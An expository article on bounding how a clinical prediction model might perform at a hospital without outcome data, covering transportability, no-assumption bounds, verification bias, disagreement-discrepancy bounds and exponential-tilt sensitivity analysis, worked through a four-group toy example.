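# Bounding how badly a clinical prediction model could perform at a hospital whose patients may differ in unknown ways

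## Why performance at a new hospital may have no single estimate

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as sepsis, readmission or death. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 70% used AI to predict the health trajectories or risks of inpatients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). But 34.4% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had evaluated none, few or only some of them for accuracy on their own patients (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*).

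The standard advice, an old principle that *Targeted validation* makes explicit, is to test a model in the population and setting where doctors will use it. This requires outcome data, which a hospital may not have. For example, a hospital might want to flag patients likely to die or return to hospital within a year of discharge. Its records contain every patient's covariates (measured characteristics), but outcomes are missing because patients move away or are readmitted to other hospitals, and nobody follows them up. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes this situation, which can arise because the outcome requires a specialised assessment or because incomplete follow-up leaves too few events to analyse.

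The source hospital is where the model was evaluated, using patients whose outcomes are known. The target hospital is one that may use the model but has no outcomes available. The problem is to say something defensible about how the model would perform at the target hospital.

### Two measures and a small example

A model's expected loss is its average penalty for prediction error in a population. For the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

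The calculations from here on use one toy example. Patients at both hospitals fall into four equally large risk groups, and the model gives the same four predictions at each hospital. At the source hospital, the outcome rate in each group equals the model's prediction. No one has observed the outcomes at the target hospital.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients, both hospitals | Outcome rate, source | Outcome rate, target | Conditional loss, source |
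|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.05 | unseen | 0.0475 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0.10 | unseen | 0.0900 |
| 0.30 | 25% | 0.30 | unseen | 0.2100 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.60 | unseen | 0.2400 |

Conditional loss is the model's average loss among patients with the same values of chosen variables, here the patients in one risk group. In the top group, the model predicts a risk of 0.60 and 60% of patients have the outcome. Each of them contributes a loss of (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, and each of the other 40% contributes 0.60² = 0.36, so the group's conditional loss is 0.24. The mean of the four conditional losses is 0.147, the source Brier score. A model that predicted the overall outcome rate of 26.25% for every patient would have a Brier score of 0.194.

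If each group has 100 patients, 105 patients have the outcome and 295 do not, which makes 30,975 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The AUROC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The model ranks 21,800 pairs correctly and ties on 5,875, so its AUROC is 0.80.

The model predicts every group's risk exactly but still has a loss, mostly from the two highest-risk groups, because outcomes are much harder to predict at a true risk of 0.60 than at 0.05. Both measures therefore depend on who the patients are as well as on the model. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) derives the AUROC from the distribution of risk in a population and finds that it depends heavily on the mean risk.

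### How the two hospitals may differ

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the predictors, the outcomes, and the relationship between them. It gives ordinary causes for these changes: different coding in different record systems, a move from hospital wards to community patients, or a model so useful that it changes treatment and therefore the outcomes it was meant to predict.

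Under covariate shift, the target has a different mix of patients, but patients with the same covariates have the same risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a widely used sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in one US health system. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC was 0.88 among patients triaged as urgent and 0.74 among those needing immediate attention. A hospital with more patients in the second group could have a different overall AUROC without any change in individual risks. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a covariate a prediction error modifier, because it is associated with the size of the model's errors. In their artificial example, such a covariate is high more often at the target, and mean squared error rises from 0.47 at the source to 0.74 at the target, although the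 relation between covariate and outcome is the same in both.

A shift in outcome frequency means the outcome is more or less common at the target hospital than in the training data. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that abnormal images made up 48.4% of the system's training data but 27.9% of the test set at Phu Tho General Hospital. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal images caught, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Differences in scanners and in the mix of diseases may also have contributed, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to outcome frequency.

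In the strict version of this shift, called label shift, patients with the outcome have the same distribution of covariates at both hospitals, as do patients without it, and only the outcome rate differs. By Bayes' theorem, the risk for a given set of covariates must then also change. If the outcome rate in the toy case fell from 26.25% to 15% in this way, patients with a predicted risk of 0.60 would have a true risk of about 0.43.

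Estimating performance at a new hospital from its outcome rate requires an assumption about what else stayed the same. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) supplies code for three alternative assumptions. Suppose the model flags the upper two groups of the toy case, so that 45% of flagged source patients have the outcome, and we know only that a third hospital has an outcome rate of 15%. If predictive values carry over, 45% of flagged patients there will also have the outcome. If sensitivity and specificity carry over, 29% will. Under a proportional-odds assumption, which scales the odds of the marker and of the outcome's other causes by one common factor, 33% will.

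The remaining possibility is a shift in the outcome given the covariates, where patients with the same recorded covariates have different outcome probabilities in the two hospitals. Dutta and colleagues scored the same encounters under three definitions of sepsis, which changed the outcome labels but not the covariates or predictions. Incidence was 2.9% and AUROC 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 1.2% and 0.94 under the definition based on a federal quality measure, and 2.0% and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore differ this much in incidence and AUROC if they recorded sepsis differently.

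### The assumption that yields one number

Patient records at the target hospital show its mix of covariates but nothing about its outcomes. A single estimate therefore requires the transportability assumption, which is that patients with the same measured covariates have the same outcome probability in both hospitals. It also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every covariate pattern found at the target can occur at the source. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives an example in which overlap fails. Emergency department data cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

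Write *x* for a covariate pattern. The two assumptions together give

$$\text{expected loss at target}=\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\;\ell_{\text{source}}(x),$$

where $P_{\text{target}}(x)$ is the share of target patients with pattern *x* and $\ell_{\text{source}}(x)$ is the conditional loss among source patients with that pattern. The reasoning is short. Expected loss at the target is always the average, over its own patients, of its own conditional losses. Those losses depend on the predictions, which the model fixes, and on the outcome probabilities, which transportability equates with the source's. Overlap ensures that there are source patients from whom to estimate them.

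In the toy case the groups are equally large at both hospitals, so the estimates for the target equal the source values, a Brier score of 0.147 and an AUROC of 0.80. If the target's patients had been split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the four groups, the same formula would have given a Brier score of 0.182.

An equivalent calculation weights each source patient in proportion to the odds that a patient with those covariates comes from the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues tried it in 10,000 simulated datasets. For a correctly specified model, the true mean squared error at the target was 45.8; the unweighted source estimate averaged 22.5 and the weighted one 45.8. The simulation satisfied both assumptions by design, so it is evidence that the correction works when they hold, but not that they hold between real hospitals. For the AUROC, *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*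 (2024) gives estimators of both kinds and a doubly robust one that combines them.

The formula holds even if the prediction model is badly specified, because such a model still has a well-defined loss. *x* can also include covariates that are not inputs to the model, since making transportability plausible may take many more covariates than a practical model uses.

Whether transportability is true is another matter. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call it untestable with data of this kind, often uncertain, and in some applications controversial. Two versions of the toy target hospital show why. In one, all four outcome rates match the source. In the other, the rate in the group with predicted risk 0.10 is really 0.30, perhaps because this hospital discharges such patients too early. The Brier score is 0.147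 in one version and 0.187 in the other, and the AUROC 0.80 or 0.74. But the patient records are the same in both, down to the last covariate, and no analysis of those records can favour either. (Overlap concerns only covariates, so analysts can check it in principle, though that becomes difficult when there are many of them.)

### Why more patients do not help

Suppose the hospital's clinicians are confident about three of the four rates but will say only that the rate in the 0.10 group is between 0.10 and 0.30. The Brier score is then between 0.147 and 0.187. This is an example of partial identification, in which data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range but not to a single value, however large the sample. The identification range is the interval from the lowest to the highest performance compatible with the data and assumptions, before adding sampling error.

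Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as the source sample grows. With 1,000 source patients, a 95% confidence interval for the source Brier score would extend roughly 0.013 to either side of the estimate, and with 100,000 it would extend about 0.0013. The identification range stays 0.040 wide in both cases, because more source patients do not supply the missing information about the target's outcomes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) makes the same point more generally. When several possible target populations fit the data and assumptions but give different answers, increasing the source sample cannot remove the uncertainty.

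Published confidence intervals usually cover only sampling error, so they can look more reassuring than they should. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 (interval 0.81 to 0.83) at the University of Michigan and 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Sepsis incidence ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the sites. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the sites were not quite testing the same model. Still, Michigan's interval would have been a poor forecast for Cleveland, where the AUROC was higher by several times the interval's width.

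### What goes into a bound

If no single estimate is available, one can instead compute the worst value or the whole range. Every such bound has a performance measure, a shift set and an optimization. The shift set, which the optimization literature calls an uncertainty set, is the collection of possible target populations. The optimization searches this set for the poorest value of the measure, which is the worst-case performance.

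The calculation above used the Brier score as its measure, and its shift set contained every target hospital whose rate in the 0.10 group was between 0.10 and 0.30 and whose other three rates matched those at the source. The loss rises steadily with the rate in the 0.10 group, so the worst case is at 0.30. For the same shift set, the worst-case AUROC is 0.74. Both figures would get worse with a wider shift set. A worst-case figure means very little without its shift set, and most of the room for disagreement about these methods is in how to choose that set.

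Published methods specify the three parts differently. Steingrimsson and colleagues keep expected loss as the measure and use an exponential tilt, which raises or lowers the outcome probabilities according to a single sensitivity parameter. This parameter is a number that sets how far an assumption is allowed to fail, and it cannot be estimated from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues search for the subpopulation of a given size with the highest average loss. Jalaldoust and colleagues take the worst case over all causal models that fit both the source data and a causal diagram marking which mechanisms may differ between the populations.

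These methods also differ in the data they need. The exponential tilt method uses covariate records from the target hospital, so the patient mix is known and only the outcome rates are uncertain. The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues needs only a single evaluation dataset from the source. A developer can therefore run it before there is a buyer, but the shift set must then cover differences in patient mix that a target hospital could have looked up. Techniques for developing models differ in a similar way. Ploddi and colleagues found that techniques aimed at a specific new population either need data from it, as reweighting does, or rely on additional assumptions, usually causal ones.

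Covariate records help for the toy hospital because they show that its four risk groups are the same size as the source's. Only the outcome rates in those four groups remain unknown.

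## What unlabelled patients at the target hospital can establish

The toy target hospital has each patient's covariates and the model's prediction. These records are enough to bound the model's Brier score without any assumption about outcomes. The range is very wide, but it is a sensible place to start because any narrower range requires a further assumption.

### Bounds with no assumption about outcomes

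In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1989) showed that when some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons, the average outcome can still be bounded if every outcome must lie between known limits. Suppose a hospital followed up 70% of its patients and 20% of those had died. The known deaths are 14% of all patients. The other 30% might all have survived or all have died, so the true death rate is between 14% and 44%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the corresponding range for the mean of any outcome scaled from 0 to 1, and the width of that range is always the share of missing outcomes. At the target hospital every outcome is missing, so the outcome rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

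The range for the model's loss is narrower than that, because the predictions are known. If a patient's predicted risk is *p*, the Brier loss is *p*² without the outcome and (1 − *p*)² with it. Whatever happened to the patient, the loss is at least the smaller of these and at most the larger. Averaging over the *n* target patients gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{p_i^2,(1-p_i)^2\}\;\le\;\text{Brier score}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{p_i^2,(1-p_i)^2\}.$$

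For the four risk groups of the toy example, the two possible losses are:

| Predicted risk | Loss without the outcome | Loss with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |

The smaller losses average 0.066 and the larger ones average 0.641. The Brier score would be 0.066 if everyone in the top group had the outcome and nobody else did, and 0.641 if everyone outside the top group had it and nobody in the group did. The records are consistent with both cases, so no other analysis of them could narrow the range.

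For each patient the two losses differ by |1 − 2*p*|, so confident predictions add much more to the width than predictions near 0.5, which add almost nothing. A model that predicted 0.5 for everyone would be useless, but its Brier score would be 0.25 at any hospital, which is much better than the toy model's worst case.

A hospital may also know how common the outcome is, perhaps from a registry, without knowing which patients had it. A patient with outcome *y* (0 or 1) has a loss of *p*² + *y*(1 − 2*p*). In the toy example, the average of *p*² is 0.116, and having the outcome raises a patient's loss by 0.90, 0.80 or 0.40 in the lower three groups and reduces it by 0.20 in the top one. If the outcome frequency is 25%, the worst arrangement puts every outcome in the lowest-risk group, and the Brier score is 0.116 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.341. The lower end stays at 0.066 because the best case already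 had an outcome frequency of 25%.

So knowing the frequency removes about half of the range for the Brier score. It does not narrow the range for the AUROC, which is still 1 if all the outcomes are in the top group and 0 if they are all in the bottom group.

A flat prediction of 25% for every patient would have a Brier score of 0.1875 at this hospital, well inside the range of 0.066 to 0.341, so the records cannot show that the model is better than no model. Without further assumptions, unlabelled records can never show that any model is useful, because they cannot rule out that outcomes at the target hospital are unrelated to the covariates. In that case, no model could beat a flat prediction at the outcome frequency.

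The predictions for unlabelled patients, combined with the outcome frequency, can sometimes be enough to reject a model. If the outcome frequency at the target were 10%, the toy model's Brier score would be between 0.096 and 0.206, while predicting 10% for every patient would score 0.090. The model predicts far too many outcomes for such a hospital, and would do worse than the constant prediction whichever patients had the outcome.

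Statisticians have long known that these ranges are wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often very conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) still recommends starting with them, because no inference from the data is more credible. The usual alternative is to assume that missing outcomes are distributed like observed ones, which gives a single number but may be hard to believe. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that conclusions become less credible as the analyst assumes more. Extra data can ease the trade-off. One example is the outcome frequency, which can also help set a sensitivity parameter.

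### When the source hospital has missing outcomes too

The range of 0.066 to 0.641 uses no source outcomes. Most ways of narrowing it do, and source outcomes are often incomplete. Clinicians order a test when they suspect something, so a hospital may have outcomes only for patients who looked ill. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and researchers who study diagnostic tests call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

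The distortion can be large. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, imagines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A screening test has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of diseased people who test positive) and a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy people who test negative). Doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative. Among the verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%, because the data omit most of the cases the test missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared. The share of positive results that are correct is still accurate, at 47%, because verification depended only on the test result.

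*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) applies the no-assumption idea to this problem. It computes sensitivity and specificity for every possible number of diseased patients among the unverified positives and the unverified negatives. Kosinski and Barnhart call the resulting set of pairs the test ignorance region.

Alonzo illustrates it with a study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, in which 487 emergency patients with chest pain had a stress echocardiogram. Only 78 then had angiography, which shows whether a patient has coronary artery disease. Of the 80 patients who tested positive on the echocardiogram, 50 had angiography, and 43 of those had the disease. Of the 407 who tested negative, 28 had angiography, and 15 of those had the disease. Any number of the other 30 positives and 379 negatives could have had the disease,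 so the echocardiogram's sensitivity could be anywhere from 9.8% to 83.0% and its specificity from 26.0% to 98.2%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the same unknown patients, so the data are more informative than these two separate ranges suggest. The verified patients alone give a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%. Both figures are within their ranges, but they can't both be true. A sensitivity of 74.1% allows at most about ten missed cases among the 379 unverified negatives. The rest must then be healthy, which puts specificity at 91% or more. The region of possible pairs can therefore rule out a published estimate even without assumptions.

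A standard correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that disease is equally common in verified and unverified patients with the same test result. It gives a sensitivity of 24.0% and a specificity of 94.4%, which is a pair inside the region. But it implies that over half of the patients with a negative result had coronary disease, because 15 of the 28 verified ones did. Doctors presumably sent those 28 for angiography because something else about them was worrying. If so, the true sensitivity is higher than 24%.

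Suppose the same thing happens at the toy source hospital, which tests everyone in the upper two risk groups but only half of the patients in the lower two. Among tested patients in the lower two groups, the outcome rates are still 0.05 and 0.10. The true rate is then between 0.025 and 0.525 in the lowest group and between 0.05 and 0.55 in the next. Even if transportability holds perfectly, the Brier score at the target could be anywhere from 0.131 to 0.344, whereas with complete source labels the same assumption gave exactly 0.147.

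The same difficulty arises with decision rules. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) compares an existing rule with a proposed one when outcomes are known only for people the existing rule selected. Without assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the people whom only the new rule would select could have the outcome. The old records are therefore less informative about a new rule that departs further from current practice.

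### Assumptions that bring back a single estimate

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, set out what it takes to get one number when the target has no outcomes and the source has only some. They keep transportability and overlap, and add two assumptions about testing at the source. Patients with the same covariates must have the same outcome probability whether or not clinicians tested them, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of a test. Then

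$$\text{expected loss at target}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\right],$$

where *L* is a patient's loss, *D* is 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, and π(*x*) is the share of source patients with covariates *x* who had the test. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the target, and source clinicians tested half of them, each tested one counts four times. In the half-tested toy hospital this brings back the estimate of 0.147. Ulichney and Coston's own estimator combines these weights with a regression model of the loss, which makes it less sensitive to errors in estimating either.

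They tested it on eICU, a database of over 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. The model came from one hospital, and the targets were three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that the truth was known. Older patients had a higher risk and a lower chance of a recorded outcome, and the labelled share was kept at about 30%. The combined correction had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for patient mix overestimated the error, especially as testing became more selective. The advantage of the combined correction was less clear on root mean squared error, which also counts random variation. A simpler method did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the intervals at the third were too wide to show which was better.

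Ulichney and Coston also used real laboratory results, such as troponin (a marker of heart damage), which are recorded only when a clinician orders the test. The methods sometimes gave quite different answers, but there was no way to tell which was closest to the truth because untested patients had no recorded outcomes.

Further simulations broke the assumptions one at a time. Every estimator became more biased as a hidden variable's influence on both testing and outcomes grew, and the same happened when transportability failed. The data cannot show whether either assumption holds. The assumption about testing is especially doubtful in hospitals, where a doctor may order a troponin test because a patient looks grey and sweaty, and the record may not mention the patient's appearance.

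### Bounds from a second classifier

The no-assumption range allows outcomes at the target to follow any pattern. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, narrow the possibilities by assuming, roughly, that the true pattern is no worse for the model than the worst reasonably simple one. They measure performance by the error rate, the share of cases a classifier puts in the wrong class. If the toy model flags only patients with a predicted risk above 0.5, it misses 5%, 10% and 30% of patients in the three lower groups and wrongly flags 40% of the top group, so its source error rate is 21.25%.

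Take the model *h* and any other classifier *h′*. Their disagreement discrepancy is the share of target patients to whom they assign different classes, minus the same share at the source:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\text{disagreement}_{\text{target}}(h,h')-\text{disagreement}_{\text{source}}(h,h').$$

If a rule *y\** gives every patient's true class, then the model is wrong exactly when it disagrees with *y\**, so its target error is its source error plus Δ(*h*, *y\**). This is true by definition, but it doesn't help yet because *y\** is unknown at the target.

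Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to match the model's classes at the source and contradict them at the target as often as possible. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule, Δ(*h*, *y\**) ≤ Δ(*h*, *h′*). With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, this gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{target}}(h)\le\widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{source}}(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

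where hats mark sample estimates and *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of source and target patients. The last term is an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 patients at each hospital and δ = 0.01, it adds 0.11.

The argument for the assumption is that nobody chose the true outcomes to make this model wrong, whereas the critic is designed to contradict it. If even the critic's search finds no simple rule that agrees with the model at the source and disagrees with it at the target, a large rise in error is unlikely. The set of rules the critic can use is in effect the shift set. Rosenfeld and Garg found that shrinking this set tightened the bounds up to a point, after which the bounds began to fail.

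Suppose the toy target's patients are split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the four groups, and transportability holds. The true error rate is 27.5%. The critic with the largest discrepancy contradicts the model in the upper two groups, which contain 70% of target patients and 50% of source patients, so its discrepancy is 0.20. The resulting bound, before sampling error, is 41.25%, which is valid but loose. Simple reweighting would have given exactly 27.5%. The bound is more useful when overlap fails, because there are no source losses to reweight for patients unlike any at the source, but the critic can still be trained on their covariates.

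Rosenfeld and Garg's bound still depends on transportability, because it assumes one true labelling rule for source and target. In the toy hospital with equal groups, any critic that sees only the risk groups has a discrepancy of zero, so the bound is the source error, 21.25%, plus the sampling allowance. If the outcome rate in the 0.10 group is really 0.30 at the target, the true error there is 26.25%. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the allowance happens to be large enough to cover the difference, but with 100,000 it is about 0.01, and the bound falls below the true error.

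Mishra and Liu (2025) show in *ODD* that if the labelling rules may differ, the bound needs an extra term, equal to the lowest combined error that any single classifier could have on the two populations. If two hospitals had identical patients but defined sepsis differently, and so disagreed on 2% of labels, this term would be at least 0.02. Calculating it requires labels from the target hospital, so Mishra and Liu also assume a common labelling rule and set the term to zero.

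### How disagreement bounds did in tests

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their method on 11 datasets of everyday objects, satellite pictures and medical images, using several ways of training the model. Excluding one kind of training, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the model's output scores, and was off by 15 percentage points on average. When the critic used the network's richer internal features, the bound always held but was off by 28 points on average. Four existing methods that estimate accuracy without labels were closer on average, by up to 8 points, but their estimates were at or below the true accuracy in only 12% to 30% of cases. They were not designed as bounds, but unbiased estimates would be at or below the true accuracy about half the time, so these methods tended to overestimate it.

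The exception was domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target examples look alike to the network. The critic then has few differences to exploit, so its discrepancy shrinks whether or not the model is accurate. With output scores, the bound held in only 75% of these cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from the assumption, which is an advantage of making it explicit. The toy hospital with equal groups has the same problem because its patients already look exactly like the source's.

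ODD, short for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, is Mishra and Liu's attempt to tighten the bound. Where source and target cases look alike, the original method pulls the critic in two directions, towards matching the model on source cases and contradicting it on very similar target cases. This can make the critic more pessimistic than it needs to be. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and give less weight to disagreement on target cases that resemble the source. They repeated most of the earlier image tests and added a set of online comments:

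| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Share of cases safe | Share safe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, internal features | 0.284 | 100% | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, output scores | 0.153 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| ODD, internal features | 0.254 | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| ODD, output scores | 0.119 | 93.4% | 73.3% |

The first two columns of figures exclude adversarial training. ODD's bounds are tighter, but with output scores they failed in 6.6% of cases, when δ allowed 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that their classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. None of these tests applied a risk model to patient records. The error rate is also a poor measure for rare outcomes, because if 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never predicts it has an error rate of only 3%.

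ODD also assumes that, within the region of overlap, the model's errors make up no larger a share of target cases than of source cases. A change in patient mix alone can violate this assumption. In the toy hospital with the 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% split, all four groups occur at both places, so the whole population is in the overlap. If the critic gets no credit for disagreement there, the bound falls from 41.25% to 21.25%, which is below the true error of 27.5%. This happens even though transportability holds in the example and the older, looser bound was correct. Mishra and Liu's version uses gradual weights instead of a sharp boundary, so it might not fail as badly.

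## Letting outcome rates differ by a limited amount

A disagreement bound depends on how simple the second classifier must be, and few clinicians could say what limit suits their hospital. They can better judge how far outcome rates might differ from those at the source. A cardiologist may not know whether her patients die more often than similar patients elsewhere, but she could probably say that their odds of death are not ten times higher.

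### One number that moves every outcome rate

Steingrimsson and colleagues relax the transportability assumption with an exponential tilt. For a binary outcome, the tilt multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^η, at every covariate pattern. The odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of no outcome, so a risk of 0.60 means odds of 1.5. The sensitivity parameter η is zero if transportability holds and positive if the outcome is more likely at the target. An η of 0.69 doubles the odds.

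Write *g*(*x*) for the outcome probability of source patients with covariates *x*, and *m*<sub>η</sub>(*x*) for the probability at the target. Then

$$\frac{m_\eta(x)}{1-m_\eta(x)}=e^{\eta}\,\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_\eta(x)=\frac{e^{\eta}g(x)}{e^{\eta}g(x)+1-g(x)}.$$

A patient's loss is *L*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) with the outcome and *L*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) without it. Both depend only on the prediction, so the tilt changes how often each one occurs but not their sizes. Averaging over the target's patients gives

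$$\text{expected loss at target}(\eta)=\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\,\big[m_\eta(x)L_1(x)+(1-m_\eta(x))L_0(x)\big].$$

This works for any measure that averages a loss over patients, but not for the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. In the toy example, halving and doubling the odds has these effects:

| Predicted risk | Outcome rate, odds halved | Outcome rate, odds doubled | Loss, odds halved | Loss, odds doubled |
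|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.182 | 0.052 | 0.155 |
| 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.462 | 0.161 | 0.275 |
| 0.60 | 0.429 | 0.750 | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| All patients | 0.171 | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.182 |

The Brier score therefore ranges from 0.128 to 0.182, compared with the source value of 0.147. A higher outcome rate increases the loss in the lower three groups, where predictions are below 0.5, and reduces it in the top group.

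The name comes from the general form of the model, which multiplies the source's probability for each outcome value *y* by e^{η*y*} and rescales the results to sum to one. The same tilt can therefore describe outcomes such as length of stay or blood pressure. *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* (2024) uses it to extend a trial's findings on the effects of political advertising to other voters.

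One way to interpret a uniform tilt is as selection into the target hospital. Among patients with the same recorded covariates, the odds of being there are e^η times as high for those who will have the outcome as for those who will not. This could happen if family doctors send their frailest patients there and the records do not mention frailty.

The other is through label shift, which multiplies the odds at every covariate pattern by the same factor, the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds. But label shift also changes the mix of covariates, which would be visible in the target's records. The toy target has the same mix as the source, so label shift cannot explain a tilt there.

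### Estimating the loss for each value of η

The outcome probabilities *g*(*x*) are unknown in practice, and the analyst has to estimate them from source patients. Models of this kind are called nuisance models, because the analysis needs them although nobody is interested in them for their own sake. The plug-in estimator puts the estimate ĝ into the formula and averages over the *n*<sub>0</sub> target patients:

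$$\hat\phi_{\text{plug}}(\eta)=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\hat b(x_i),\qquad \hat b(x)=\frac{e^{\eta}\hat g(x)L_1(x)+(1-\hat g(x))L_0(x)}{e^{\eta}\hat g(x)+1-\hat g(x)}.$$

If ĝ is wrong, so is the answer. The augmented estimator adds a correction based on the losses of source patients:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{aug}}(\eta)=\hat\phi_{\text{plug}}(\eta)+\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}\frac{1-\hat p(x_i)}{\hat p(x_i)}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta y_i}}{e^{\eta}\hat g(x_i)+1-\hat g(x_i)}\cdot\big\{L_i-\hat b(x_i)\big\}.$$

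Here p̂(*x*) is the estimated probability that a patient with covariates *x* in the pooled records comes from the source. The first fraction weights source patients to match the target's covariate mix. The second fraction applies the tilt, giving patients with the outcome more weight when η is positive. The term in braces is the difference between a patient's actual loss and the expected loss used in the plug-in estimator.

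When η = 0, the second fraction equals 1 and the estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the right answer if either ĝ or p̂ is correct. For any other η, the weights depend on ĝ, so a correct p̂ is not enough if ĝ is wrong. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the estimator is still consistent if ĝ is correct, even if p̂ is not.

Suppose an analyst studying the toy hospitals ignores the risk groups and sets ĝ to 26.25% for everyone. Without a tilt, the plug-in estimate of the Brier score is 0.240, while the augmented estimator still gives the correct 0.147. With a tilt that doubles the odds, the correct value is 0.182. The plug-in estimate is then 0.313 and the augmented estimate is 0.196, so the correction removes most of the error but not all of it.

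The augmented estimator also lets the analyst use flexible models, such as generalised additive models, which fit curves instead of straight lines. Estimates from these models often converge slowly, and the plug-in estimator would then converge slowly too. In the augmented estimator, errors in ĝ are multiplied by errors in p̂ or by themselves, so moderately small errors have little effect on the result. Ordinary confidence intervals can then remain valid in large samples.

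Steingrimsson and colleagues also give a version that restores double robustness. It directly models the odds of being at the target for patients with a given outcome, instead of building those odds from ĝ and p̂. But this requires a parametric formula, so the analyst can't use flexible models.

### Using the outcome frequency to choose η

Since the data cannot determine η, Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest starting from the target's outcome frequency μ, if it is roughly known. The analyst then solves

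$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\frac{e^{\eta}\hat g(x_i)}{e^{\eta}\hat g(x_i)+1-\hat g(x_i)}=\mu.$$

The left side is the outcome frequency that the tilt would produce among the target's actual patients. It rises with η, so each frequency corresponds to one value of η. If clinicians at the toy target believe that between 20% and 35% of their patients have the outcome, that range implies an odds factor between 0.64 and 1.75 and a Brier score between 0.133 and 0.174.

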